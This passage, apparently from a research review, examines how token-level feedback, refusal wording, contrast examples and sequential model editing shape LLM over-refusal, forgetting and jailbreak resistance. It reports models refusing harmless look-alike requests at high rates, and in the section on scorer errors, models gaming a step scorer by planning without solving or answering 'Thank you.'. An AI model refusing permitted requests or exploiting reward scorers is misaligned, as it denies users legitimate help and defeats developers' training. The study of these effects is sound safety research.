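With 277 pairs each, training on successive edits scored 155 points higher than training on ranked answers, but only 8 points higher than training on fully edited answers, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings. A pair made from an original and its full rewrite doesn't show the training algorithm which edit fixed which fault. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a better answer to learn from, and little from locating each fault. Using nearly five times as many pairs added only 14 points, which was also not significant.

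Training on small edits with DPO could make the model degenerate catastrophically, so the researchers used a related loss better suited to similar responses. They measured only the quality of answers to held-out prompts, so it remains unknown whether the model also changed answers that people had been happy with.

Feedback can also be too fine. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Dense Reward*, split the error in a set of rewards into two parts:

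error = Σ (true reward of each token − reward of its segment)² + c²K

K is the number of segments and c² is the variance of the scorer's random error on each. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 100-token answer are bad, with a true reward of −1 each, and the rest have a true reward of 0. If c² is 0.25, one score for the whole answer gives an error of 9.25, and a score for every token gives 25. Three segments, with the bad tokens as the middle one, give 0.75. More detail helps only when the segments match the faults and the scorer is reliable at that scale. On general tasks such as writing articles, the researchers found that scoring by steps was less accurate than scoring whole answers.

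### A teacher that scores every token

Developers now often get token-level feedback from another model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, computes how likely it would have been to write each token. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it has just written itself. The reward for a token is

reward = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ)

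If the student gave a token a 60% chance and the teacher gave it 5%, the reward is about −2.5. If the student gave it 30% and the teacher 32%, the reward is about 0.06, so training barely changes the probabilities of tokens on which the two models agree.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post, compares detailed feedback to having a chess coach grade each move, and ordinary reinforcement learning to learning only who won. In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher model penalised the words that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

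Thinking Machines found that a student trained with this method could match a teacher trained by reinforcement learning in a seventh to a tenth of the training steps the teacher had needed. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used the same method to learn from more than ten specialised teachers.

On-policy distillation can also reverse side effects of other training. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chats, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned about the company. Here the detailed feedback protected old behaviour, much as C3PO's protected answers do.

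### Forgetting and the learning rate

Several experiments measure forgetting, which is the loss of abilities the training was not meant to affect. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student, and gives the teacher copy an example solution. The paper reports much less forgetting than with supervised fine-tuning. But both methods give feedback on every token, so detail alone cannot explain the difference.

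*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares token-level feedback from a self-teacher with group relative policy optimization, which scores each answer as a whole. Both methods train on the model's own answers. On a programming task, token-level feedback better balanced learning the task with keeping earlier abilities, as measured on three held-out tests.

But Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found that the same detailed feedback can cause either very little forgetting or a great deal. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students, varying the learning rate and whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. Who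 wrote the text mattered much less. With one of the two loss functions they tried, the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy on the trained task. *iSDFT* (2026) also cites an experiment in which training on the model's own text increased forgetting.

General benchmarks only partly test for overcorrection, because models with nearly equal scores can differ widely in over-refusal, as they did in Si and colleagues' experiment.

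### Token-level training for safety

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Their teacher was a frozen copy of the student with an added instruction. The instruction encouraged refusal on harmful requests and a helpful answer on harmless ones. The student did not receive the instruction and learned from the teacher's probabilities at every token. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on fixed answers the models had generated beforehand.

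The table shows the average refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions and the harmless requests in the WildJailbreak collection. Before training, the rate was below 2% in all five models.

| Model | Fixed answers | Token-level teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 8.0% | 4.1% |

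Compared with training without it, the token-level teacher lowered over-refusal by 2.9 points on average and reduced harmful responses by 4.7 points. It did not prevent overcorrection, since every model refused more harmless requests than before training. The reduction in over-refusal came entirely from WildJailbreak. On XSTest, over-refusal was 0.6 points higher with the token-level teacher than without it, although all the rates there were 5.2% or lower.

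The experiment also does not isolate the effect of detail. Supervised fine-tuning supplies a target for every token too, and in both methods the model wrote the text itself. The methods differed in whether the model wrote it before or during training, and in how much information each target carried. Fu and colleagues also instructed their teacher to be helpful on harmless requests, but the fixed answers to those requests were written without that instruction.

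Their analysis of individual tokens suggests why detailed feedback might not stop refusals from spreading. The teacher and the untrained student disagreed most within the first ten tokens, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". Feedback was therefore concentrated on a few words, as proponents of the coarseness view recommend. But helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones start with the same words, so changing only the start of an answer can still affect answers to many different requests.

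Two related methods have encouraging but incomplete results. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with look-alikes (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) from 94.4% to 81.6%, and that self-distillation with a written safety policy reduced it less. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students showed no over-refusal on them. Those instructions came from AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness, and were not chosen to resemble harmful requests.

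In other results, token-level feedback overcorrects. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes models that collapsed in training because pressure to be safe also affected how expressively they wrote. According to *EOPSA* (2026), an instruction to refuse also changes the teacher's style, so many of its token scores reflect style rather than safety. *EOPSA* adds that the teacher's guidance breaks down late in an answer if the student has begun unsafely. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes a similar decay in distillation generally, as the student's text moves away from anything the teacher would write. Feedback on every token can therefore be detailed but poorly targeted.

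### Errors in the scorer

The main objection to detailed feedback is that each additional score gives the model another chance to exploit a scorer's mistakes. This problem is well documented for process reward models, which score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward checks only the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the scorer favours steps that only look plausible, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

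Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Stop Summation* and partly fixed it. They trained a process reward model on human judgements of mathematical steps, then used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. The standard method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The invented solution below has three good planning steps followed by two faulty solving steps.

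| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| Plan 2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Plan 3 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Solve 1 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Solve 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Under the sum rule, training makes the first planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely. The models learned to plan at length without solving anything, and training collapsed at step 25. One model's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80.

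Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing, so extra planning no longer earns extra credit. With this rule, the same model reached 49.3% accuracy, about the same as with outcome rewards alone (48.3%), and it needed roughly 30% as many training steps to reach a given accuracy.

The exploitation returned at step 270. Models began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, because the scorer rated each step without information about whether more would follow. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems reduced the exploitation and raised the score to 53.3%. Both fixes made the feedback coarser, since the minimum rule gives many steps the same credit and an outcome reward applies to the whole answer.

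*ScalePRM* (2025) found that how models exploit the scores depends on how developers combine them. Adding the average step score to the outcome reward led models to inflate the number of steps, while another method led them to put everything into a single step.

Thinking Machines calls the reward in on-policy distillation "unhackable", because a student model can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. That removes the incentive to fool a separate scorer, but the student still learns the teacher's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results show how step scores can distort the trained behaviour, but not how they affect other behaviour.

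### Safe completions

OpenAI tried to reduce overcorrection by changing what it gave the model feedback on. Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

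Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. One reward model scores its safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to the fireworks request scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while general advice on licences and safe equipment might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. A full, safe answer to a harmless question gets a reward of 1, so a needless refusal lowers the reward by 0.9. The model also learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited but safe one, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

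To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 ChatGPT user requests about illicit behaviour, some of which were harmless. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's responses clearly unsafe.

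This success does not support the coarseness view, because the reward is still a single number for the whole answer. The helpfulness score discourages needless refusal, which is closer to what contrast examples do. The experiment did not isolate the effect of that score, since OpenAI also changed the safety score, the example responses and parts of the safety policy.

It also provides little evidence about over-refusal. An automatic grader scored helpfulness from 1, for a bare refusal, to 4, for a full answer. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose by more than one point on malicious requests but only slightly on harmless ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from more useful replies to requests the model should not fully answer. A separate test of 620 biology requests included harmless ones that looked dangerous. The safe-completion model was as safe as the other model and about half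 a point more helpful, but that average combines risky and harmless requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones either model refused.

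## Excess refusal: the number of corrections or their balance

If refusal training makes a model refuse harmless requests, a developer can use fewer refusals or add contrast examples that show the model when to answer. Experiments since 2023 have tried both. When the training set is one-sided, more refusals usually increase over-refusal, but the effect often levels off, and the wording of the refusals can matter more than their number. Contrast examples remove much of the over-refusal even if the number of refusals stays the same, although they make the model somewhat less safe.

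### Early evidence from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

In 2023, many open models had been trained to follow instructions on data with few or no refusals, and they followed harmful instructions too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three such models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests in the safety examples came from an Anthropic collection of hired workers' attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of which were refusals.

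Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B, an early model from Meta, gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. Its general abilities hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. Bianchi and colleagues note that this result agrees with Meta's 2023 study of Llama 2, in which safety data did little harm to helpfulness as long as the model also had enough helpfulness data.

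Over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples. With 2,000 examples, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, taken from an early version of XSTest. A rate near 50% on so few prompts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%, so the test can show a large rise but not where it begins.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of safety examples from that of their share of the training set, which rose from 0.5% to 9%. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that another cause of excess refusal was a lack of harmless training requests like those in XSTest. Their results on phrasing fit the similarity view. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions, such as to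 write a guide to breaking into one.

### The wording of refusals

*Refuse without Refusal* varied both the number of refusals and their content. It split each refusal into a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you with that request," and the reason that followed it. For a request about counterfeit money, the reason was that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties. It trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the sentence alone, the reason alone or both. Each training set also contained 1,024 ordinary examples.

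The table gives averages over the four models. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's safe questions that the models refused, and harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests they answered in the MaliciousInstruct test.

| Safety examples | Share of training set | Over-refusal, sentence only | Over-refusal, sentence and reason | Over-refusal, reason only | Harmful compliance, sentence only | Harmful compliance, sentence and reason | Harmful compliance, reason only |
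|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 54% | 58% | 30% | under 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 512 | 33% | 63% | 61% | 30% | under 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 67% | 60% | 36% | under 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 71% | 62% | 37% | under 1% | 2% | 3% |

When the refusals contained only the stock sentence, using eight times as many raised over-refusal from 54% to 71%. The extra examples barely improved safety on this test, because models trained on 256 examples already answered fewer than 1% of the harmful requests. When the refusals also gave a reason, over-refusal started high and rose by only four percentage points.

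Training on reasons alone gave the lowest over-refusal in every model at every dataset size. With 2,048 examples, these models still refused fewer harmless questions (37%) than models trained on 256 examples that included the stock sentence (54% or 58%). All the training sets were one-sided, so the wording made a large difference without any contrast examples.

The absolute rates depend on a strict judge, which counted any answer containing a disclaimer as a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasons alone complied with 71% of XSTest's safe questions according to this judge, 74% according to human readers, and 81% according to a more lenient judge.

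Length does not explain the difference. When the researchers cut each reason to its first sentence, making it about as long as the stock refusal, over-refusal stayed at about 30%. Keeping both the stock refusal and the reason, but moving the refusal from the beginning of the response to the end, lowered over-refusal from 58% to 41%, although the number of corrections and almost all of their content stayed the same.

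Putting the fixed opening "Thank you for asking!" before every reason raised over-refusal from 30% to 49%, even though the phrase is not a refusal. This fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that identical refusals push a model's parameters in similar directions. If every response to an alarming request starts with the same words, the model can learn to produce those words whenever a request looks alarming, and the reason that follows them starts to steer the answer toward caution. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones lowered over-refusal from 58% to 49% on average, but made no difference in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

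In another experiment, the researchers trained on reasons and added the refusal sentence only to the safety examples whose requests contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. The chosen word was "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with look-alikes containing the chosen word fell by an average of 14 percentage points. Compliance with look-alikes containing the other words fell by an average of 2.5 points, entirely because of questions about money. About fifty repetitions of the refusal sentence were therefore enough to make one word more likely to trigger a refusal.

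More specific reasons also reduced excess refusal. The models refused 23% of XSTest's safe questions when the reason named the requested action, compared with 36% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". This provides some support for the coarseness view, since specific reasons give the model more information about what was wrong with the request. However, compliance on MaliciousInstruct was also higher with specific reasons, at 6% compared with 3% for generic ones.

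It is less clear how much dropping the refusal sentence reduces safety. In the main comparison, with 256 safety examples, models trained on reasons alone answered about 5% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, compared with 2% for models trained on both the reasons and the refusal sentence. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, both figures were 1% or less. A response that calls an action illegal and dangerous without declining to help is harder to classify than a refusal, which may be why the judges disagreed.

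After training on 256 stock refusals, Llama-3.1-70B refused 62% of the safe questions, compared with 52% for the 8-billion-parameter version. With reasons alone, the 70B model refused 25%. The comparison between the two sizes gives no evidence that a larger model would separate look-alikes from harmful requests without help.

The effect also appeared without any training. The researchers gave base models a prompt containing five example exchanges, three of which dealt with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 48% of XSTest's safe questions when those three included both a refusal sentence and a reason, and 19% when they included only a reason. Because no parameters changed, the model must have picked up the pattern from the examples, which fits the inference view better than an account based on parameter updates. Since three corrections were enough to produce the effect, the number of corrections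 can explain little of it.

### Larger datasets and mixing ratios

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared training sets over a much wider range of sizes. Two of the sets, TRIDENT-Edge and TRIDENT-Core, contain only harmful requests with safe responses. A third, WildJailbreak, also includes harmless prompts that look harmful. The researchers trained two models on each full set and on a random sample of 2,400 examples. They also built their own set, LIS (Less Is Safer), with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 contrast examples.

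The table shows the average rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests across six prompt sets, and the average over-refusal rate across five sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training set | Contrast examples | Size | Llama 3.1, unsafe | Llama 3.1, over-refusal | Qwen3.5-9B, unsafe | Qwen3.5-9B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | No | 2,400 | 2% | 52% | 5% | 35% |
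| TRIDENT-Edge | No | 19,000 | 2% | 49% | 3% | 40% |
| TRIDENT-Core | No | 2,400 | 3% | 48% | 4% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Core | No | 26,000 | 3% | 51% | 4% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 2,400 | 18% | 37% | 10% | 33% |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 262,000 | 11% | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| LIS | Yes | 2,400 | 4% | 28% | 10% | 16% |

Making the one-sided sets eight to eleven times larger changed over-refusal only slightly, raising it by two to five points in three comparisons and lowering it by three in the fourth. Making WildJailbreak 109 times larger lowered over-refusal by eight points in one model and five in the other. If more safety training caused over-refusal regardless of what the examples showed, this dataset, by far the largest, should have increased it the most.

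The small changes from 2,400 one-sided examples upwards suggest that most of the harm comes early. The learning-dynamics formula predicts something like this, since later corrections have less effect, but it doesn't fit every result. In *Refuse without Refusal*, over-refusal from the stock sentence kept rising up to 2,048 examples, long after the models had stopped answering most harmful requests.

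The comparison between one-sided and two-sided sets of equal size is flawed because LIS contains half as many safety examples as the TRIDENT samples, which could account for some of its lower over-refusal. The models trained on LIS were also less safe than those trained on the TRIDENT samples, by about two percentage points for Llama 3.1 and five for Qwen3.5-9B.

LIS also had unusually difficult contrast examples. One model rewrote harmless prompts until a safety classifier flagged them, and another checked that they were still harmless. This may explain why Qwen3.5-9B refused only 16% of look-alikes after training on LIS but 33% after training on 2,400 random WildJailbreak examples.

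Adapting a finished model to a task such as school mathematics can weaken its refusals. Developers may mix in safety examples to preserve them, and must then choose what proportion to use. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied this proportion for three models in *DataRx*. Better safety generally came with more over-refusal on XSTest.

However, a higher proportion of safety examples did not reliably make the models safer, because the effect depended on where the examples came from. With one safety example for every hundred task examples, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 7.5% of harmful prompts, averaged over seven tasks, when the safety examples were drawn at random from the Aegis dataset. The figure was 59% when they came from the BeaverTails dataset, compared with 20% when there were no safety examples. The researchers attribute the BeaverTails result to noisy examples in that dataset.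 The number of safety examples in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much refusal it teaches.

### Adding contrast examples to a fixed number of refusals

A cleaner test keeps the refusals the same and adds contrast examples. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests. They used three styles of reasoning in the responses. Without contrast examples, the model's over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.8% before training to as much as 54.7%.

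The researchers then added 100 of XSTest's safe questions with helpful answers and tested the model on the other 150. Over-refusal was 6.7–12%, depending on the style of reasoning. The average success rate of three kinds of attack, one of which simply asked the harmful question, rose from 1.3–2% to 4–7.3%, compared with 63% before safety training.

Adding one contrast example for every ten refusals removed most of the over-refusal. But the contrast examples and the test questions came from the same collection, which has only ten types of safe question, so a model could learn much of what the test required from ten examples of each type.

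Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 made the model much safer and raised over-refusal slightly. Their standard training set included the contrast examples, which may be why over-refusal rose less than in the experiments with one-sided sets.

### Self-Mined Hardness

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) makes the most careful comparison of this kind. It uses jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play or a hypothetical question. The look-alikes here are prompts with the same kind of disguise but a harmless request.

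The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 5,000 jailbreak prompts and generated 64 responses to each. They used a vote among three classifiers to label each response as harmful or safe. The model gave only safe responses to 2,607 prompts and only harmful responses to five. The remaining 2,388 drew both kinds, so the researchers could use one of the model's own safe responses as the target. They ranked these prompts by the share of harmful responses and trained the model on either the hardest half or a random half.

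In the mixed runs, one contrast example followed each correction. Each contrast example paired a harmless prompt that looked harmful with a helpful response the model itself had written. The corrections and their order stayed the same as before, so adding contrast examples doubled the amount of training without changing the number of corrections.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Attack success is the share of jailbreaks in WildJailbreak's test set that produced a harmful response, and the other columns show how often the model refused harmless prompts.

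| Training | Attack success | Refusal of look-alikes (WildJailbreak) | Refusal of look-alikes (WildGuardMix) | Refusal of ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half with contrast examples | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
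| Random half with contrast examples | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Corrections alone raised refusal of look-alikes from 20–22% to 74–84%. Adding contrast examples lowered it to 30–51%, but attack success was three to five points higher than with corrections alone. The contrast examples also reduced refusal of ordinary prompts, even though they were all disguised prompts.

The researchers used a control run to test whether any further fine-tuning would have had the same effect. They trained the model on an equal number of ordinary prompts, with responses it had written itself. Refusal of look-alikes rose by 8 to 10 points, compared with 54 to 61 points after training on the two sets of corrections, so the corrections caused most of the increase.

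A longer control run, with as many examples as a mixed run, also gives a fairer baseline for the mixed runs. After it, the model refused 30.5% of WildJailbreak's look-alikes and 24.2% of WildGuardMix's. After training on the random half of the corrections plus contrast examples, it refused 30.0% and 39.8%. By this comparison, the contrast examples, which came from WildJailbreak, removed all the excess refusal on that test but left 15.6 percentage points of it on WildGuardMix.

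In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, more of the excess refusal remained. Refusal of look-alikes rose from 14–22% to 90–94% with corrections alone and fell to 52–72% with contrast examples. Attack success fell from 20.1% before training to about 1% with corrections alone, then rose to 3.4% or 6.8% with contrast examples. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less capacity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

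Equal numbers of corrections and contrast examples still left a lot of over-refusal, which is a little surprising because a smaller proportion of contrast examples was enough in the worked example on similarity. But the 8-billion-parameter model already answered these disguised harmless prompts more than 80% of the time, so the contrast examples had little to change at the start of training.

The loss of safety was also less uniform than Gupta and colleagues suggest. On WildGuardMix's harmful prompts, attack success for the larger model rose from 3.2% before any training to 4.4% after training on the random half with contrast examples, and fell only to 2.9% with the hardest half. Neither result fits their statement that the mixed models stayed well below the original model on all three safety tests.

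### Why the hardest cases caused more over-refusal

When training included contrast examples, the hardest half of the corrections made both models safer than the random half did, but it also led them to refuse more look-alikes, by 11 to 19 points in the larger model and 14 to 18 in the smaller one. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because the hardest prompts push a model toward refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, while a broader selection teaches it finer distinctions.

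A simpler explanation is that corrections on the hardest prompts change the model more. The published distribution implies that the larger model had given harmful responses nearly 40% of the time to prompts in the hardest half, but only about 20% of the time to prompts in a random half. It already handled many prompts in the random half safely almost every time, so training on them changes little. Both runs used the same contrast examples, so those examples had more to counteract when the corrections came from the hardest half.

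*DataRx* provides separate evidence that corrections have more effect where the model is failing. It split harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered, and paired all of them with the same refusal sentence. Training on the answered prompts made all three models safer than training on the refused ones.

This would also explain why the hardest half left the models both safer and more prone to over-refusal. Attack success was about three points higher with the random half in both models, whereas one might expect a random half that taught finer distinctions to reduce over-refusal without making the models less safe.

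The results without contrast examples partly fit. The larger model refused look-alikes five or six points more often with the hardest half than with the random half. The smaller model showed no consistent difference, perhaps because it refused more than 90% of look-alikes either way, which left little room for an increase. The results for ordinary prompts fit less well, because the hardest half did not consistently lead to more refusal than the random half.

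The similarity between jailbreaks and harmless prompts may also matter. A model probably processes the jailbreaks that often get past it much as it processes harmless prompts, so training it to refuse those jailbreaks could affect more of the harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues did not measure this. They also tested only two models from one family and list a single random seed, so another run might give somewhat different gaps.

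### Number, share and timing

None of these experiments tests the frequency view directly, because none varies only the timing of the corrections. When researchers added refusals to a fixed number of ordinary examples, they also increased the refusals' share of the training set and the total amount of training.

In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, adding contrast examples cut corrections from 100% to 50% of the examples. A proponent of the frequency view could argue that the model improved because corrections were half as frequent. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed another run with an ordinary example after each correction instead of a contrast example. They argue that ordinary prompts would not have helped, since over-refusal doesn't occur mainly on prompts that look harmless, but they did not test this.

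Other results make it unlikely that the frequency of corrections explains over-refusal. In the experiment on reasoning models, adding 100 contrast examples to 1,000 refusals lowered the share of corrections only from 100% to 91%, yet over-refusal fell from as much as 54.7% to at most 12%. When Xue and colleagues replaced their ordinary examples with a few closely matched contrast examples, the share of refusals in the training set rose greatly, but over-refusal fell.

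The spacing of examples also means something different in fine-tuning than in practising a movement. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm combined ten consecutive examples before each parameter update. With corrections alone, each update used ten corrections, while in the mixed runs it used five corrections and five contrast examples. Every update therefore included corrections in both cases, but in the mixed runs it also included examples that pushed the model in the opposite direction.

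The order of the corrections might matter too. Runs on the hardest half used the most difficult prompts first, while runs on the random half used prompts in random order. Comparing them therefore can't separate the effect of which corrections were chosen from the effect of their order. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter could train two models on the same refusals and contrast examples, alternating them for one model and presenting them in separate blocks for the other.

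A developer who has no suitable contrast examples can still reduce the number or weight of refusals, but this can reduce safety more than it improves compliance. When Chen and colleagues halved the weight of the refusals in a two-sided training set, the model lost far more safety than it gained in compliance. Reducing refusals in one-sided sets may improve compliance more, with little loss of safety, at least when the refusals consist of a stock sentence. In *Refuse without Refusal*, 256 such refusals already prevented nearly all compliance on MaliciousInstruct, and the next 1,792 mostly added over-refusal.

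### Over-refusal in released models

Models released for general use refuse far fewer harmless questions than most of these experimental ones. *Refuse without Refusal* applied its strict judge to four open models from 2024, which refused between 4% and 24% of XSTest's safe questions.

| Model | Refusal of XSTest's safe questions | Compliance with MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 4% | 78% |
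| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 24% | 4% |

The two models with the lowest over-refusal were also the least safe. Their developers have not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the differences come from the number of refusals, their balance or something else.

A model can have a low over-refusal rate and still refuse most harmful requests. In their study of reasoning models, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, released in 2025, refused 2.7% of the XSTest questions they used and gave unsafe responses to 4% of 50 plainly harmful requests. However, two methods of disguising the same harmful requests succeeded 84% and 92% of the time. Training the model to resist these attacks with the three most effective kinds of reasoning example raised over-refusal to between 6% and 14.7%, even though the training set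 included contrast examples.

XSTest also understates over-refusal on harder prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before Gupta and colleagues trained it further, refused 4.5% of ordinary harmless prompts but more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A developer who tested only short, direct questions could miss most of the over-refusal.

All of these figures describe open models that researchers ran themselves, so the refusals came from the models and not from a company's external classifier. In a commercial product, such a classifier may block a request before it reaches the model or stop the answer afterwards. The user sees a refusal either way, but adding contrast examples to the model's training would not fix one that came from the classifier. To find the source, a company can run the same harmless prompts with the classifier on and off. Only the refusals that remain with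 it off come from the model.

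## What happens when many small edits are made in sequence

Model editing changes one fact or narrow behaviour at a time, often by altering a model's weights directly instead of training it on examples. Researchers have applied thousands of edits in sequence to a single model, which tests whether many narrow corrections add up to broad damage. Some methods cause severe damage within a few hundred edits, while others leave most of the model's measured abilities intact after ten thousand.

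Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Three measures show whether the edit worked and left unrelated facts unchanged.

| Measure | Example prompt | Answer the model should now prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Eiffel Tower is in | Rome |
| Generalisation | To see the Eiffel Tower, go to | Rome |
| Specificity | The Louvre is in | Paris |

Each score is the share of such prompts on which the model prefers the right answer. Specificity, which some papers call locality, serves the same purpose as look-alike requests in tests of over-refusal. The false target is typical, since CounterFact, a standard dataset, pairs true statements with deliberately false replacements (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*).

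### How ROME changes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats a matrix W inside the model as a memory. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", W receives a vector k, called the key, and turns it into another vector, the value Wk, which carries information about the tower to later layers. An edit has four steps:

1. Find the layer on which recall of the fact depends most.
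2. Record the key k at the last token of the subject.
3. Search for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Rome".
4. Change W so that it turns k into v*.

In its simplest form, the last step adds this to W:

ΔW = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k·k)

For any other key k′, the edit changes the value by (v* − Wk) × (k·k′)/(k·k). The last fraction measures how much k′ overlaps with k, so here too an edit has more effect on similar keys.

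Small overlaps can add up. Suppose a fact's key has an overlap of 0.1 with the key of every edit, and all the edits are the same size. Each edit then changes that fact's value by a tenth of the edit's size. After 1,000 edits, the total change is about three times the size of one edit if the changes point in random directions (0.1 × √1,000), and 100 times if they all point the same way. ROME's full formula reduces the overlap with keys that are common in ordinary text, but cannot remove it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which solves for many edits together and spreads them over several layers.

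### Why repeated edits can ruin a model

ROME was a large improvement on plain fine-tuning. In the ROME paper's tests, fine-tuning GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on single facts gave 100% efficacy, but the model got nearly 90% of neighbouring prompts wrong. But ROME had serious problems of its own. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a single ROME edit could make a model collapse, mostly when the subject was one common word at the start of the prompt. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that editing one fact at a time, with either ROME or MEMIT, made neighbouring facts deteriorate steadily.

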